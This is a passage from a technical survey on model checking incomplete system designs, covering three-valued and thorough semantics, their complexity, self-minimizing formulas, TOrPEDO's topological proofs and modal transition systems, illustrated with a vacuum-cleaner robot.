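Label-filling suits a designer who has fixed the state machine and is only deciding what the agent does in each state. The completeness preorder suits a designer who may still let the agent remember more, such as whether an idle robot has just finished cleaning. The linear preorder is harder to interpret as a design rule, because an agent usually has to act before it knows what will happen next.

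Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik point out in *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms* that their thorough semantics differs from the original one. This is because they fix in advance which concrete states each abstract state stands for, and consider only systems that fit this assignment.

### What the sharper answer costs

One of the two questions, whether some completion violates φ, is no harder than ordinary model checking. To answer it, Godefroid and Jagadeesan combine the partial design with a Büchi automaton for ¬φ and let each unknown value match both true and false. A single violating run is enough, so an ordinary search for an accepting cycle answers the question. The search takes time linear in the size of the design, and the problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula. This method works for the completeness and linear preorders. For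 label-filling, it could report violations that no completion has, because a run could use different values for the same unknown each time it returned to a state.

Finding out whether some completion satisfies φ is much harder, because every run of the same completion must satisfy it. Under the completeness preorder, the problem resembles a two-player game. At each state, one player fills in the unknown values and the other then picks the next transition. The first player wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies φ. Some completion satisfies φ exactly when the first player can win whatever the second player does.

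In 2000, Bruns and Godefroid reported that this problem is EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. They also reported that the time is quadratic in the size of the design. Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof. The problem is in fact 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential. The time is still polynomial in the size of the design, but the degree depends on the formula.

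The error came from using a nondeterministic automaton for φ, which may have to guess how a run will continue. Suppose φ is X p ∨ X q, and the initial state has two successors, one where only p holds and one where only q holds. Every run satisfies φ, but the automaton may guess at the first step which disjunct will hold. The 2000 construction allowed only one guess for both branches, and either guess is wrong on one of them, so the construction could miss completions that satisfy φ.

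Godefroid and Piterman's algorithm avoids guessing by making the automaton deterministic:

1. Translate φ, of length n, into a Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states.
2. Convert this into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each letter it reads. This can take another exponential, giving up to 2^(2^O(n log n)) states. The new automaton gives each state a rank, and accepts a run if the lowest rank that occurs infinitely often is even.
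3. Combine the deterministic automaton with the partial design to form the game, and decide who wins. The time is the size of the game raised to a power that grows with the number of ranks.

The proof that no algorithm can do fundamentally better uses a problem called realizability. It concerns formulas about input signals, which the environment controls, and output signals, which the system controls. A formula is realizable if some strategy for choosing the outputs at each step, based on the inputs so far, satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding whether a formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-hard.

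Godefroid and Piterman turn any realizability problem into a partial design. The design has one state for each combination of inputs and a transition from every state to every other, so the inputs can arrive in any order. All the outputs are unknown. A completion assigns outputs to each sequence of inputs, which is what a strategy does, and it satisfies the formula exactly when the strategy does. A method for generalized model checking would therefore also solve realizability. This design has exponentially many states, but they also show how to reduce it to a constant number, so the difficulty comes from the formula and remains even when the design is small.

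For many common requirements, the checking time grows only linearly or quadratically with the size of the design. Godefroid and Piterman show that it is linear for safety properties, such as all four of the robot's requirements. It is quadratic for response properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and for persistence properties, such as "from some point on, the robot stays off". It is also quadratic for requirements that the system satisfy certain safety and response properties if its surroundings satisfy certain others. These formulas have deterministic automata with at most three ranks, which keeps the power in the third step small. Godefroid and Jagadeesan had claimed linear time for persistence properties, but their proof relied on the same faulty construction.

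Under the linear preorder, the question is whether every run has some completion that satisfies φ. Bruns and Godefroid expected this to be no easier. Godefroid and Piterman showed that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, so it needs exponential memory, and takes linear time in the size of the design. They modify the Büchi automaton for φ so that it fills in unknown values as it reads them, then test whether it accepts every run of the design. A nondeterministic automaton is enough here because the unknown values can be filled in differently for each run.

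The following bounds for label-filling are derived here and do not come from the cited papers. If the design has k unknown values, an algorithm can try all 2^k combinations in turn, running an ordinary model checker on each and reusing the same memory. The memory it needs is polynomial in the combined size of the design and the formula, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, since ordinary LTL model checking is the case k = 0 and is already PSPACE-hard. The time is at most 2^k times that of one ordinary check, and the same series of checks answers both questions.

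Label-filling is thus easier than the completeness preorder as the formula grows, but it can be harder as the design grows. A second argument, also derived here, shows this with the problem of colouring the nodes of a graph in three colours so that no two neighbours match. Take a connected graph and make each node a state and each edge a pair of transitions, one in each direction. Leave two propositions, a and b, unknown in every state. The formula requires that a and b are never both true, and that at least one of them changes at every step:

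G(¬(a ∧ b) ∧ ¬((a ↔ X a) ∧ (b ↔ X b)))

The three remaining combinations of values act as colours, so some label-filling satisfies the formula exactly when the graph has a three-colouring. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Under the completeness preorder, some completion always satisfies the formula, because it can alternate between two colours from one step to the next.

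| Question | In the length of the formula | In the size of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued verdict | PSPACE-complete | linear time |
| Does some completion violate φ? (completeness or linear preorder) | PSPACE-complete | linear time |
| Does some completion satisfy φ? (completeness preorder) | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial, and linear for safety properties |
| Does some completion satisfy φ? (linear preorder) | EXPSPACE-complete | linear time |
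| Does some completion satisfy φ? (label-filling) | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete for some fixed formulas |

### Formulas for which the cheap check is exact

For many formulas, the extra work would not change the verdict. Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, call a formula self-minimizing if the three-valued semantics and the thorough semantics give it the same verdict on every partial design. They also give a simple test that takes time linear in the length of the formula. If no proposition occurs both with and without a negation after all negations are pushed inward, as in the two-run method, the formula is self-minimizing.

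The test works because the pessimistic structure differs from a real completion only in making both p and its partner *not_p* false. If each proposition occurs in only one polarity, the rewritten formula contains only one member of each pair, so the other's value does not affect the result.

A real completion can therefore match the pessimistic structure on everything the formula mentions. If the formula contains p without a negation, the completion sets the unknown values of p to false. If the formula contains only ¬p, the completion sets them to true, which makes *not_p* false. The completion then violates the formula whenever the pessimistic structure does. The opposite choices give a completion that matches the optimistic structure in the same way.

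If the three-valued verdict is unknown, the pessimistic structure violates the formula and the optimistic one satisfies it. Both structures are completions, so the thorough verdict is also unknown. This holds under all three notions because both completions are label-fillings, which count under each notion.

All four of the robot's requirements pass the test.

| | After pushing negations inward | Without negation | With negation |
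|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | G(¬suck ∨ reached) | reached | suck |
| φ2 | G(¬move W on) | on | move |
| φ3 | G(move ∨ ¬on ∨ suck) | move, suck | on |
| φ4 | ¬suck W (move ∧ ¬suck) | move | suck |

For φ1, the imitation of the pessimistic structure sets *suck* to true and *reached* to false in MOVING, the only combination that violates the requirement.

The test applies to one formula at a time. Suppose the designer adds a fifth requirement, that the robot draws dust whenever it moves (G(move → suck)). This formula also passes the test. Its verdict is unknown because *suck* is unknown in MOVING, and the verdict for φ4 is unknown too. But the fifth requirement requires *suck* to be true in MOVING, while φ4 requires it to be false the first time the robot gets there. Each requirement can be satisfied alone, but no completion satisfies both.

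The three-valued check still returns "unknown" when the two formulas are joined with "and", since min(?, ?) = ?. The joint formula fails the polarity test because *suck* and *move* each occur both with and without a negation. The thorough semantics gives the correct verdict, false, under all three notions of completion. A designer who checks requirements one by one can therefore see several of them marked "unknown" and not realise that they conflict.

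Passing the polarity test is sufficient for a formula to be self-minimizing, but not necessary. Godefroid and Huth point out that (¬q1 ∨ q2) ∧ (¬q2 ∨ q1), which means that q1 and q2 have the same value, is self-minimizing even though both propositions occur in both polarities.

Menghi and colleagues state that the two semantics coincide for self-minimizing formulas, but this can fail under label-filling, their definition of completion, which is narrower than Godefroid and Huth's. For example, the formula p ∨ X ¬p, "p now, or not p at the next step", is self-minimizing under the completeness preorder, where the first two steps of a run can have independent values for p. On the single looping state with p unknown, however, both label-fillings satisfy the formula, because one makes p true now and the other makes p false at the next step. The three-valued verdict is unknown, so the three-valued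 check is not exact under label-filling. Only the polarity test guarantees exactness under both definitions.

If a formula is not self-minimizing, an engineer may be able to replace it with a self-minimizing one, called its semantic minimization, whose three-valued verdict always matches the thorough verdict on the original. For example, the semantic minimization of q ∧ (p ∨ ¬p) is q. Godefroid and Huth report that every formula of propositional logic has a semantic minimization, though it may be much longer than the original. Some LTL formulas have no semantic minimization in LTL, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. These formulas do have one in the modal μ-calculus, a more expressive logic.

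### Published specification patterns

Engineers often build requirements from standard templates, such as "p never happens" or "every p leads to a q". In *Efficient Patterns for Model Checking Partial State Spaces in CTL & LTL*, Antonik and Huth (2006) took popular templates from a public repository and determined for which of them the faster check recognises every case where all implementations satisfy the requirement. It does so for many. For the others, the check loses precision because a single proposition occurs in both polarities. Antonik and Huth found a semantic minimization for each of these in the same logic that is only linearly longer.

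A requirement about an interval shows how one proposition can end up in both polarities. The designer of the robot might ask that, once the robot is on, it draws no dust before it reaches the site, if it ever does reach it:

G((on ∧ ¬reached ∧ F reached) → (¬suck U reached))

With negations pushed inward, this becomes G(¬on ∨ reached ∨ G ¬reached ∨ (¬suck U reached)). The proposition *reached*, which marks the end of the interval, now occurs both with and without a negation.

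The study is good evidence that engineers can check individual requirements with little computation and without losing precision. It is weaker evidence about whole specifications, because templates that lose no precision separately can, when combined, contain the same proposition in opposite polarities, as φ4 and the fifth requirement do. It also counts templates rather than measuring how often unnecessary "unknown" answers occur when engineers check real designs.

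*On the complexity of semantic self-minimization* (Antonik and Huth, 2009) studies how hard it is to decide whether a formula is self-minimizing. Godefroid and Huth had earlier given a complete test based on automata, but these automata can be exponentially larger than the formula, so the linear polarity test is the practical choice.

### Choosing between the two semantics

The argument for the thorough semantics is strongest when an unknown verdict causes a lot of extra work. In program verification, the tool usually responds to an unknown verdict by building a more detailed abstraction. Each added predicate can double the number of states, and the process may never end. For the three-state program, a tool would try to analyse the code of f, which is impossible if the code is missing, even though no version of f could satisfy the requirement.

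Godefroid and Jagadeesan therefore recommend running the three-valued check first, running the thorough check only if the answer is unknown, and refining the abstraction only if the answer is still unknown. They argue that formulas are usually short and that algorithms rarely reach their worst case. They underestimated the running time because they relied on the EXPTIME result, but the correction matters little for safety properties, where the time is still linear in the size of the abstraction. They illustrate the gain in precision with three tiny programs, though the thorough check gains nothing on one of them. They do not measure how many refinements the thorough check would avoid on real software.

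In *Thorough Checking Revisited*, Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik describe a similar routine for the μ-calculus that takes less computation. It starts with the three-valued check and stops if the result is true or false. If the result is unknown, it tests whether the formula is self-minimizing, and stops if so, because a thorough check could not improve the answer. Otherwise, it computes a semantic minimization of the formula, which can make it exponentially longer, and runs the three-valued check again. When they presented the work, several tools implemented the three-valued semantics, but none implemented the thorough one.

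The designer of an unfinished agent has less to gain from a thorough check. An unknown verdict leaves the designer with a decision that someone has to make anyway, and existing model checkers can produce the verdict in two runs. If each requirement passes the polarity test, the thorough semantics would return the same verdicts but require more computation.

A sharper answer is most useful for finding conflicts between requirements, and the designer can often get one there without the computationally heavy algorithms. If four values are unknown, sixteen ordinary checks of the joint formula give the exact verdict under label-filling. With forty unknown values, the designer can first settle those that several unknown requirements share, such as *suck* in MOVING, and check the joint formula again after each decision.

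## Reading definitive and possible counterexamples and proofs

A verdict alone gives a designer little help with the next change. The designer still has to find which decision will settle φ1 if it is unknown, or which parts of the robot can change safely if φ2 is true. Menghi and colleagues built TOrPEDO, a tool that returns evidence with each verdict.

| Verdict | Evidence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
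| false | definitive counterexample | a run that violates the requirement because of settled values alone |
| true | definitive proof | a part of the design that, if left unchanged, keeps the requirement true |
| unknown | possible counterexample | a run that violates the requirement if unknown values turn out badly |
| unknown | possible proof | a part of the design that, if left unchanged, keeps the requirement from becoming false |

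The counterexamples and proofs come from the two structures that the model checker has already examined. If the optimistic structure contains a violating run, the violation must come from settled values, so the run is a definitive counterexample. If only the pessimistic structure contains a violating run, the run is a possible counterexample. The tool extracts a definitive proof from the pessimistic structure and a possible proof from the optimistic one.

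### The robot's counterexamples

TOrPEDO prints a counterexample as a list of states. For φ3, which requires the robot to draw dust whenever it is on and stationary, the list is OFF, then IDLE repeated forever. The designer has already set every value that matters to this counterexample, so only revising the design can make φ3 hold.

For φ1, which allows suction only at the cleaning site, the list is OFF, IDLE, and then MOVING repeated forever. The list contains only states, so the designer has to work out which values cause the violation. The run violates φ1 if *suck* is true and *reached* is false in MOVING, so making *suck* false or *reached* true there removes the violation.

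For φ4, which requires the robot to move before it may draw dust, the run starts in OFF and then repeats IDLE, MOVING, CLEANING, IDLE, OFF. Only the value of *suck* in MOVING decides whether this run violates φ4. Both possible counterexamples therefore lead the designer to the same decision.

### What a topological proof contains

A topological proof is a set of clauses, each of which fixes one part of the design.

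| Kind of clause | Example | What a revision must keep |
|---|---|---|
| label | ⟨CLEANING, *reached*, true⟩ | this value of the proposition in this state |
| outgoing transitions | ⟨OFF, {OFF, IDLE}⟩ | exactly these transitions from the state, with none added or removed |
| initial states | ⟨{OFF}⟩ | exactly these initial states |

The value in a label clause can be true, ? or false. A revision respects a set of clauses if it keeps everything the clauses fix, every state they mention, and all the old atomic propositions.

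Let Ω be a set of clauses for a design M. Ω is a definitive proof of a property φ if φ is true on M and on every revision that respects Ω. It is a possible proof of φ if φ is unknown on M and is true or unknown on every revision that respects Ω.

The preservation theorem of Menghi and colleagues follows directly from these definitions. If φ is true and a revision respects a definitive proof of φ, then φ is true on the revision. If φ is unknown and a revision respects a possible proof, then φ is true or unknown on the revision. It is harder to compute a set of clauses that meets the definition and is small enough to be useful. A set that fixed the whole design would meet the definition, but it would leave the designer able to change almost nothing.

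### The robot's three proofs

TOrPEDO returns a proof for each requirement except φ3.

| | φ1 (possible) | φ2 (definitive) | φ4 (possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | *suck* false in OFF and IDLE, *suck* ? in MOVING, *reached* true in CLEANING | *move* false in OFF and IDLE, *on* true in MOVING and CLEANING | *suck* false in OFF and IDLE, *suck* ? in MOVING, *move* true in MOVING |
| Transitions | from all four states | from all four states | from OFF and IDLE |
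| Initial states | OFF | OFF | OFF |

Each proof fixes four of the sixteen labels. The robot cannot violate φ1 in OFF or IDLE because the suction is off, or in CLEANING because the robot has arrived. It might violate φ1 in MOVING, but this is not yet definite because *suck* is unknown there. The designer can change the other twelve labels, including *reached* everywhere except in CLEANING, without making φ1 false.

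The proof of φ1 requires the transitions from all four states to stay unchanged. The robot can reach every one of these states, and a new transition from any of them could lead to a new state where the robot draws dust in the wrong place. Adding even a harmless charging state would invalidate the proof if the robot could enter it.

The proof of φ2, which forbids the robot from moving while off, also fixes every transition. Its labels ensure that the robot is stationary in OFF and IDLE and has power in MOVING and CLEANING. The designer can change *suck* and *reached* in any state.

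φ4 stops applying once the robot has moved with the suction off, so its proof fixes nothing after MOVING. The designer could add a state for emptying the dust container after MOVING, or delete CLEANING altogether.

Other proofs are possible. In IDLE, φ2 holds because the robot is stationary, but having power would also be enough, so an equally small proof could fix *on* in IDLE and leave *move* free. A proof of φ1 can use either of two labels in IDLE and either of two in MOVING, which gives four proofs of the same size. TOrPEDO returns only one proof for each requirement, so a revision that breaks the returned proof might still respect another.

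### Extracting a proof from a contradiction

To find a proof, TOrPEDO describes the design in LTL, adds the negation of the requirement, and looks for the clauses that contradict each other.

1. **Encode the design.** The tool starts from the structure that satisfies the requirement and adds a proposition p(s) for each state s, meaning "the system is now in s". It then writes the clauses in the table below.
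2. **Add the negated requirement.** No run of the structure violates the requirement, so no run satisfies all the clauses together.
3. **Extract an unsatisfiable core.** This is a subset of the clauses that is already contradictory.
4. **Map the core back to the design.** Each clause about an initial state, a transition or a label becomes the corresponding clause of the topological proof.

| What the clauses describe | Form in LTL | Number for the robot |
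|---|---|---|
| initial states | p(OFF) | 1 |
| transitions | for example, G(¬p(OFF) ∨ X(p(OFF) ∨ p(IDLE))) | 4 |
| labels | G(¬p(s) ∨ a) if a is true in s, or G(¬p(s) ∨ ¬a) if it is false | 32 |
| one state at a time | G(¬p(s) ∨ ¬p(s′)) for each pair of states | 6 |

There are 32 label clauses because the encoding includes the complementary propositions, such as *not_reached*.

For φ1, the negated requirement is F(suck ∧ not_reached). The verdict is unknown, so the tool uses the structure that favours φ1. Since the negated formula describes a violation of φ1, this structure makes both members of each unknown pair false. In MOVING, for example, *suck* and *not_suck* are both false.

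The core contains the initial clause, the four transition clauses and four label clauses. The initial and transition clauses keep the robot in the four known states forever. The label clauses make *suck* false in OFF, IDLE and MOVING, and *not_reached* false in CLEANING. *suck* and *not_reached* are therefore never both true, which contradicts the negated requirement.

When the tool maps the core back, it looks up each value in the original design. "*not_reached* is false in CLEANING" becomes ⟨CLEANING, *reached*, true⟩. "*suck* is false in MOVING" becomes ⟨MOVING, *suck*, ?⟩, because the value is unknown in the design and was treated as false only because that was the favourable reading.

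The same construction explains why the proof still holds after any revision that respects all of the proof's clauses. The revision's encoding contains the same contradictory subset, and adding clauses cannot remove a contradiction, so the revised structure also has no violating run.

### Two ways to find the core

The version of the tool that Menghi and colleagues published in 2020 uses a program called PLTL-MUP to find the core. PLTL-MUP works directly on LTL formulas and returns a minimal core, which stops being contradictory if any clause is removed. Another core may still have fewer clauses.

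Extracting cores from LTL formulas takes a lot of computation, so Menghi and colleagues added a second method in 2021. It translates the clauses into propositional logic and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft. Propositional logic cannot express time directly, so the translation covers only runs made up of a lead-in and a loop, with at most k + 1 positions (0 to k).

The translation creates a Boolean variable for each subformula at each position. Other variables record where the loop starts, and the position after the last one must agree with the start of the loop. For "until", φ U ψ holds at a position if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position. On a loop, φ could satisfy this rule alone forever even if ψ never holds, so the translation also requires ψ to hold somewhere in the loop. Z3 then returns a contradictory set of propositional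 clauses, and the tool traces each one back to the LTL clause it came from.

The result depends on k, because a violating run longer than k may exist even if the translation finds none. *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking*, by Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues, defines a completeness threshold as a bound k such that if no counterexample of length k or less exists, none exists at all.

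TOrPEDO gets its verdict from an ordinary model checker before it computes a proof, so a low bound cannot make the verdict wrong, but it can leave clauses out of the proof. Suppose k = 2 for φ1. The robot needs three steps to get from OFF to CLEANING, so the translation does not cover CLEANING, and the core can omit the label that makes *reached* true there. The designer could then set *reached* to false in CLEANING, where the suction is on. This revision would make φ1 false, yet it would comply with the supposed proof.

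With k = 3, the translation covers every state of the robot but not what comes after CLEANING, so the core can omit the transitions from CLEANING. A designer could then add a transition from CLEANING to a new state where the robot draws dust away from the site, and again the supposed proof would not rule it out. Setting k = 4 fixes this for φ1. The bound must therefore be high enough to cover the revisions that the proof permits, not only the current design.

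Kroening and colleagues point out that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as the original model-checking problem. For a requirement that a simple condition always holds, they give the greatest distance between any two states as a threshold. For a requirement that such a condition eventually holds, they use the length of the longest path without a repeated state. They also found formulas whose thresholds are exponential.

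In their experiments, Menghi and colleagues set the bound k to 86, based on the longest loop-free path and the size of the automaton for the negated requirement. They suggest that designers can instead start with a reasonably large bound and adjust it according to the running time and how much the soundness of the proof matters. Choosing the bound this way is risky if designers will use the proof to skip later checks, because an invalid proof can let a harmful revision through.

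### Revising the robot

After a revision, TOrPEDO runs a re-check, which compares the new design with the earlier proofs. It looks up each fixed label, set of transitions and set of initial states, which takes time linear in the size of the design and needs no model checker. If everything matches, the earlier guarantee still applies. Otherwise, TOrPEDO analyses the requirement again.

In the counterexample to φ3, the robot is on, stationary and not drawing dust in IDLE. The designer can remove the violation by changing any one of these three values, but each change affects the other requirements differently.

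| Change in IDLE | Proofs that fail the re-check | Verdicts after the change |
|---|---|---|
| *move* becomes true | φ2 | φ1 ?, φ2 true, φ3 true, φ4 true |
| *suck* becomes true | φ1 and φ4 | φ1 ?, φ2 true, φ3 true, φ4 false |
| *on* becomes false | none | φ1 ?, φ2 true, φ3 true, φ4 ? |

If the designer turns the suction on in IDLE, the re-check correctly warns about φ4, since the robot would draw dust before it had moved. It also warns about φ1, unnecessarily, because the verdict for φ1 does not change. Switching the power off in IDLE repairs φ3 and passes every re-check, but it defeats the purpose of IDLE, which represents a robot that is on and waiting. The re-checks do not detect this because the proofs cover only the requirements the designer has written down.

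In their 2018 account, Menghi and colleagues have the designer consult the proofs of φ1, φ2 and φ4, to preserve their results, and then make *move* true in IDLE. They overlook that the proof of φ2 fixes *move* as false there. A re-check would therefore reject the change, and the tool would have to analyse φ2 again. This analysis would return true, because the robot has power in IDLE. If TOrPEDO had returned the other proof of φ2, which fixes *on* in IDLE, the same change would have passed the re-check.

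The proof of φ4 passes the re-check, which guarantees only that φ4 is true or unknown. In fact φ4 has become true, because the robot now moves with the suction off in IDLE, before it enters MOVING. The designer would need a new analysis to learn this.

In the next revision, the designer makes *move* true in CLEANING and *reached* false in IDLE. None of the proofs, including the new ones for φ2 and φ3, depends on these two values, so all four requirements pass. Only *suck* and *reached* in MOVING are still unknown, and φ1 is the only requirement without a definite verdict.

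The 2020 paper leaves out the repair of φ3 and applies only these last two changes to the original robot. Both only fill in unknown values, so φ2 was certain to stay true, and its proof was not needed to show this. Re-checking φ1 and φ4 is more informative, because an unknown verdict can become false when a designer fills in a value.

### Good changes that fail the re-check

The most useful decision for the robot is to make *suck* false in MOVING, which makes both φ1 and φ4 true. But the possible proofs of both requirements fix this value as ?, and the re-check requires an exact match, so it rejects the change and the tool has to run the full analysis.

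The same thing happened when Menghi and colleagues applied the tool to a model of six interacting genes. The result for one requirement was unknown, and its possible proof contained an unknown value for the gene Ste11. The researchers set Ste11 to false to satisfy the requirement and then had to repeat the analysis, which returned true.

A less strict re-check could accept some of these changes. The clause behind ⟨MOVING, *suck*, ?⟩ only requires *suck* not to be true, so it also holds when *suck* is false. The tool could accept the favourable value as well as ? and still guarantee that φ1 has not become false. It would have to check the pessimistic structure to find out whether φ1 has become true.

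### What "possible" does not guarantee

A possible proof suggests, but does not guarantee, that some completion of the design satisfies the requirement. No completion does for the three-state program from the previous section. The same is true of φ4 combined with the fifth requirement, that the robot draws dust whenever it moves, because the two need opposite values of *suck* in MOVING.

TOrPEDO would still return a possible proof for the combined requirement. In the optimistic structure, *suck* and *not_suck* are both false in MOVING. The core uses one of these facts to rule out a violation of φ4 and the other to rule out a violation of the fifth requirement. When the tool maps the core back to the design, both facts become the same clause, ⟨MOVING, *suck*, ?⟩, so the designer can't see that the proof uses the unknown value in two incompatible ways.

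The tool could check for this before it discards the core. If each unknown value appears in the core only as true or only as false, setting the unknowns to those values gives a completion that satisfies the requirement. For φ1, *suck* in MOVING appears in the core as false, and making it false satisfies φ1. If an unknown appears as both true and false, the designer should investigate further, although some other completion may still satisfy the requirement.

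A possible counterexample has a similar weakness. For "always p, or always not p", it may require p to be true on one visit to a state and false on the next. No completion contains such a run unless the designer may split the state into copies with different values of p. To check a possible counterexample, the designer can list the values that the violation requires on each visit to the same state and see whether they agree.

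Neither problem arises for the robot's two unknown requirements, φ1 and φ4, taken separately, because both pass the polarity test described earlier. For each, some completion contains the possible counterexample and another satisfies the requirement.

### Deductive proofs of partial designs

Before topological proofs, researchers tried to explain positive verdicts with deductive proofs, which derive the requirement step by step using rules of inference. *From Falsification to Verification*, by Peled, Pnueli and Zuck, shows how to generate such a proof from a failed search for counterexamples. If the search finds no violating run, the graph the model checker built during the search contains the information needed to prove that none exists.

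*Building Deductive Proofs of LTL Properties for Iteratively Refined Systems* (Bernasconi, 2015) adapted this idea to designs with missing components. The tool first builds a master proof for the incomplete design, then adds a smaller proof for each component once developers supply that component. In 2017, Bernasconi and colleagues presented THRIVE, a framework that returns deductive proofs for partial Kripke structures.

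The verdict on the eye-test device described earlier is unknown, so THRIVE returns both a possible counterexample and a possible proof. The possible counterexample passes through s0, s2 and s5 and then stays in s7. The possible proof shows that, in the optimistic structure, a patient who has made an error is, at that point or later, either certified or at the first level.

The proof starts with seven pairs that the search has excluded, which combine each of the states s1 to s7 with a single automaton state. From these, a rule called "fail" derives that in each of the seven states, the patient either has made no error or will later be certified or at the first level. An induction rule then shows that this condition holds forever from s6, because it holds in s6 and the only transition from there leads back to s6. Another rule carries the result backwards from each state's successors until it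 reaches s0.

This proof gives a reason for each step, whereas a topological proof lists the relevant facts and leaves the designer to work out why they are enough. But it is less convenient during design because it refers to automaton states and intermediate formulas that the designer did not write, and it does not directly show which changes are safe. Menghi's reasons for moving to topological proofs are that deductive proofs are usually hard to understand and grow considerably with the model. Neither reason comes from a test with designers, and TOrPEDO's evaluation does not compare how well people understand the two kinds of proof.

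### Recent work on explaining why a requirement holds

The closest recent parallel to topological proofs is in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026), which covers CTL, a temporal logic that can also state that a suitable run exists. Rensink defines the evidence for a verdict as a part of the model that guarantees the same verdict in every larger model that contains it and has correct labels. He calls a state "closed" if a larger model may not add outgoing transitions to it, so closing a state has the same effect as a transition clause in a topological proof.

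Rensink's conditions also help explain why the robot's proofs fix so many transitions. One path is enough to show that the robot can reach CLEANING, and the states along it can stay open. To show that the robot can never reach some bad state, the evidence must close every state it can enter, because a new transition might lead to the bad one. LTL requirements apply to all runs, so proving them usually requires closing states in the same way. Rensink wants people to be able to read the evidence and has implemented a way to draw it, but warns that the drawings are useful only for small models.

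Other researchers generate proofs, called certificates, that a separate program can check, so engineers do not have to trust the model checker. In *A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification*, Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues have the model checker produce an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every transition preserves. The theorem prover PVS then confirms that the invariant implies the requirement. It also accounts for the simplifications that the model checker made before the search.

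Certificates can take far less computation than topological proofs. Griggio, Roveri and Tonetta (2021) found that generating them for LTL requirements added negligible work for the model checker. But a certificate shows that the answer is correct for one design, and does not list the parts a designer must preserve in the next one.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) translates certificates into plain language and takes its examples from a financial compliance system with 207 states. When the system can reach a certain state, the certificate contains a path, and the explanation gives the path's start, end and length. When it cannot, the certificate contains only the starting state, and the explanation is only that no witness exists. This second result is often the one a designer wants, for example that a robot can never draw dust away from the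 site, but the explanation gives no reason for it because the certificate contains none.

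## Other formalisms for incomplete designs

A partial Kripke structure allows only truth values to be unknown, so the designer must already know every state and transition. The table lists five other things that the designer of the vacuum-cleaner robot might not know, each with a type of model that can express it.

| What the designer does not know | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| whether an idle robot that is already at the site may start cleaning at once | modal transition system |
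| whether the robot goes to IDLE or to OFF after cleaning, when it must be able to do one or the other | system with hyper-transitions |
| whether the robot needs a charging state | partial model that allows new states |
| how the cleaning routine works | automaton with a black-box state |
| how a bought-in arrival detector behaves | known host system with an unspecified component |

### Required and optional transitions

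A modal transition system marks each transition as required or optional. Papers usually call the required transitions "must" transitions and all allowed transitions, required or optional, "may" transitions. Refinement removes some may transitions, turns some into must transitions, or both, as *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) explains.

Suppose the designer has set *suck* to false in MOVING, which makes φ1, φ2 and φ4 true. The designer now considers letting an idle robot start cleaning without travelling, and adds an optional transition from IDLE to CLEANING. A requirement then has the verdict:

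- true, if it is true on every run that the design allows
- false, if it is false on some run that uses only required transitions
- unknown, otherwise

φ1 and φ2 stay true, because the new transition leads to a state that the robot could already reach and that satisfies both. φ4, which requires the robot to move before it may draw dust, becomes unknown. The run OFF, IDLE, then CLEANING for ever violates φ4, but the designer can still leave out the transition that makes this run possible.

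Optional transitions can also make a liveness property achievable. The original robot violates the property "whenever the robot is on, it eventually draws dust" because it can idle forever. No choice of the four unknown values changes this. If the self-loops on IDLE and MOVING and the transition from IDLE to OFF are optional, the verdict becomes unknown, and removing all three makes the property true. However, nobody could then switch the robot off, so the designer would probably change the requirement instead.

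An engineer whose checker accepts only partial Kripke structures can still handle the optional transition to CLEANING. The engineer copies CLEANING, keeping the same values and outgoing transitions, and redirects the optional transition to the copy. A new proposition, *present*, is unknown in the copy and true everywhere else. The engineer then checks φ4 ∨ F ¬present, which is true on any run that uses a transition the designer decides to leave out. On the run through the copy, φ4 is false and F ¬present is unknown, so the verdict is unknown, as it should be. This translation at most doubles the number of states.

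Plain modal transition systems treat each optional transition separately. *On Refinements of Boolean and Parametric Modal Transition Systems* (2013) covers two extensions. A Boolean modal transition system specifies which combinations of transitions are acceptable, for example that the robot must be able to leave CLEANING for either IDLE or OFF. A parametric one adds parameters whose truth values stay fixed throughout the system. One parameter for "has a charging dock" could control transitions in several states, so the robot cannot have a dock in one state and lack it in another.

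A tool checks that a new modal design refines an old one by matching their states and confirming that the new design does only what the old one allows and can do everything the old one requires. A successful match guarantees that every implementation of the new design also implements the old one. The converse fails, as *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems* (2023) points out, so the check can reject a new design even when all its implementations also implement the old one.

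### Whether all completions work or one can be built

*Partial Model Checking and Partial Model Synthesis in LTL* (Cerrito, Goranko and Paillocher, 2023) allows unknown values, undetermined transitions and missing states. It distinguishes two tasks by who will complete the design. In partial model checking, someone else will, possibly an adversary, so every completion must satisfy the requirement. In partial model synthesis, the person asking will, so one completion that satisfies it is enough.

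Each task can be about every run or about at least one run, which gives four questions. The table shows the answers for the original robot, which has four unknown values. The last column is about whether the robot ever moves with the suction on.

| Question | φ1 | φ3 | F(move ∧ suck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some completion have some run that satisfies it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does some completion satisfy it on every run? | yes | no | no |
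| Does every completion have some run that satisfies it? | yes | yes | no |
| Does every completion satisfy it on every run? | no | no | no |

The two questions about every run together determine the thorough verdict described earlier.

In practice, the designer may control some unknowns and a supplier others. The designer decides whether the suction runs during travel, but the value of *reached* in MOVING may depend on a supplier's sensor. The designer then needs a choice that works whatever the supplier delivers. For φ1, keeping the suction off in MOVING is such a choice. Answering the four questions does not reveal this, because in each of them one person controls all the unknowns.

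Cerrito and colleagues answer the first question with a tableau, a graph that a program builds while it breaks the requirement into simpler obligations. For unknown values, the method works as follows:

1. Create a node containing the initial state, the requirement and the truth values settled so far.
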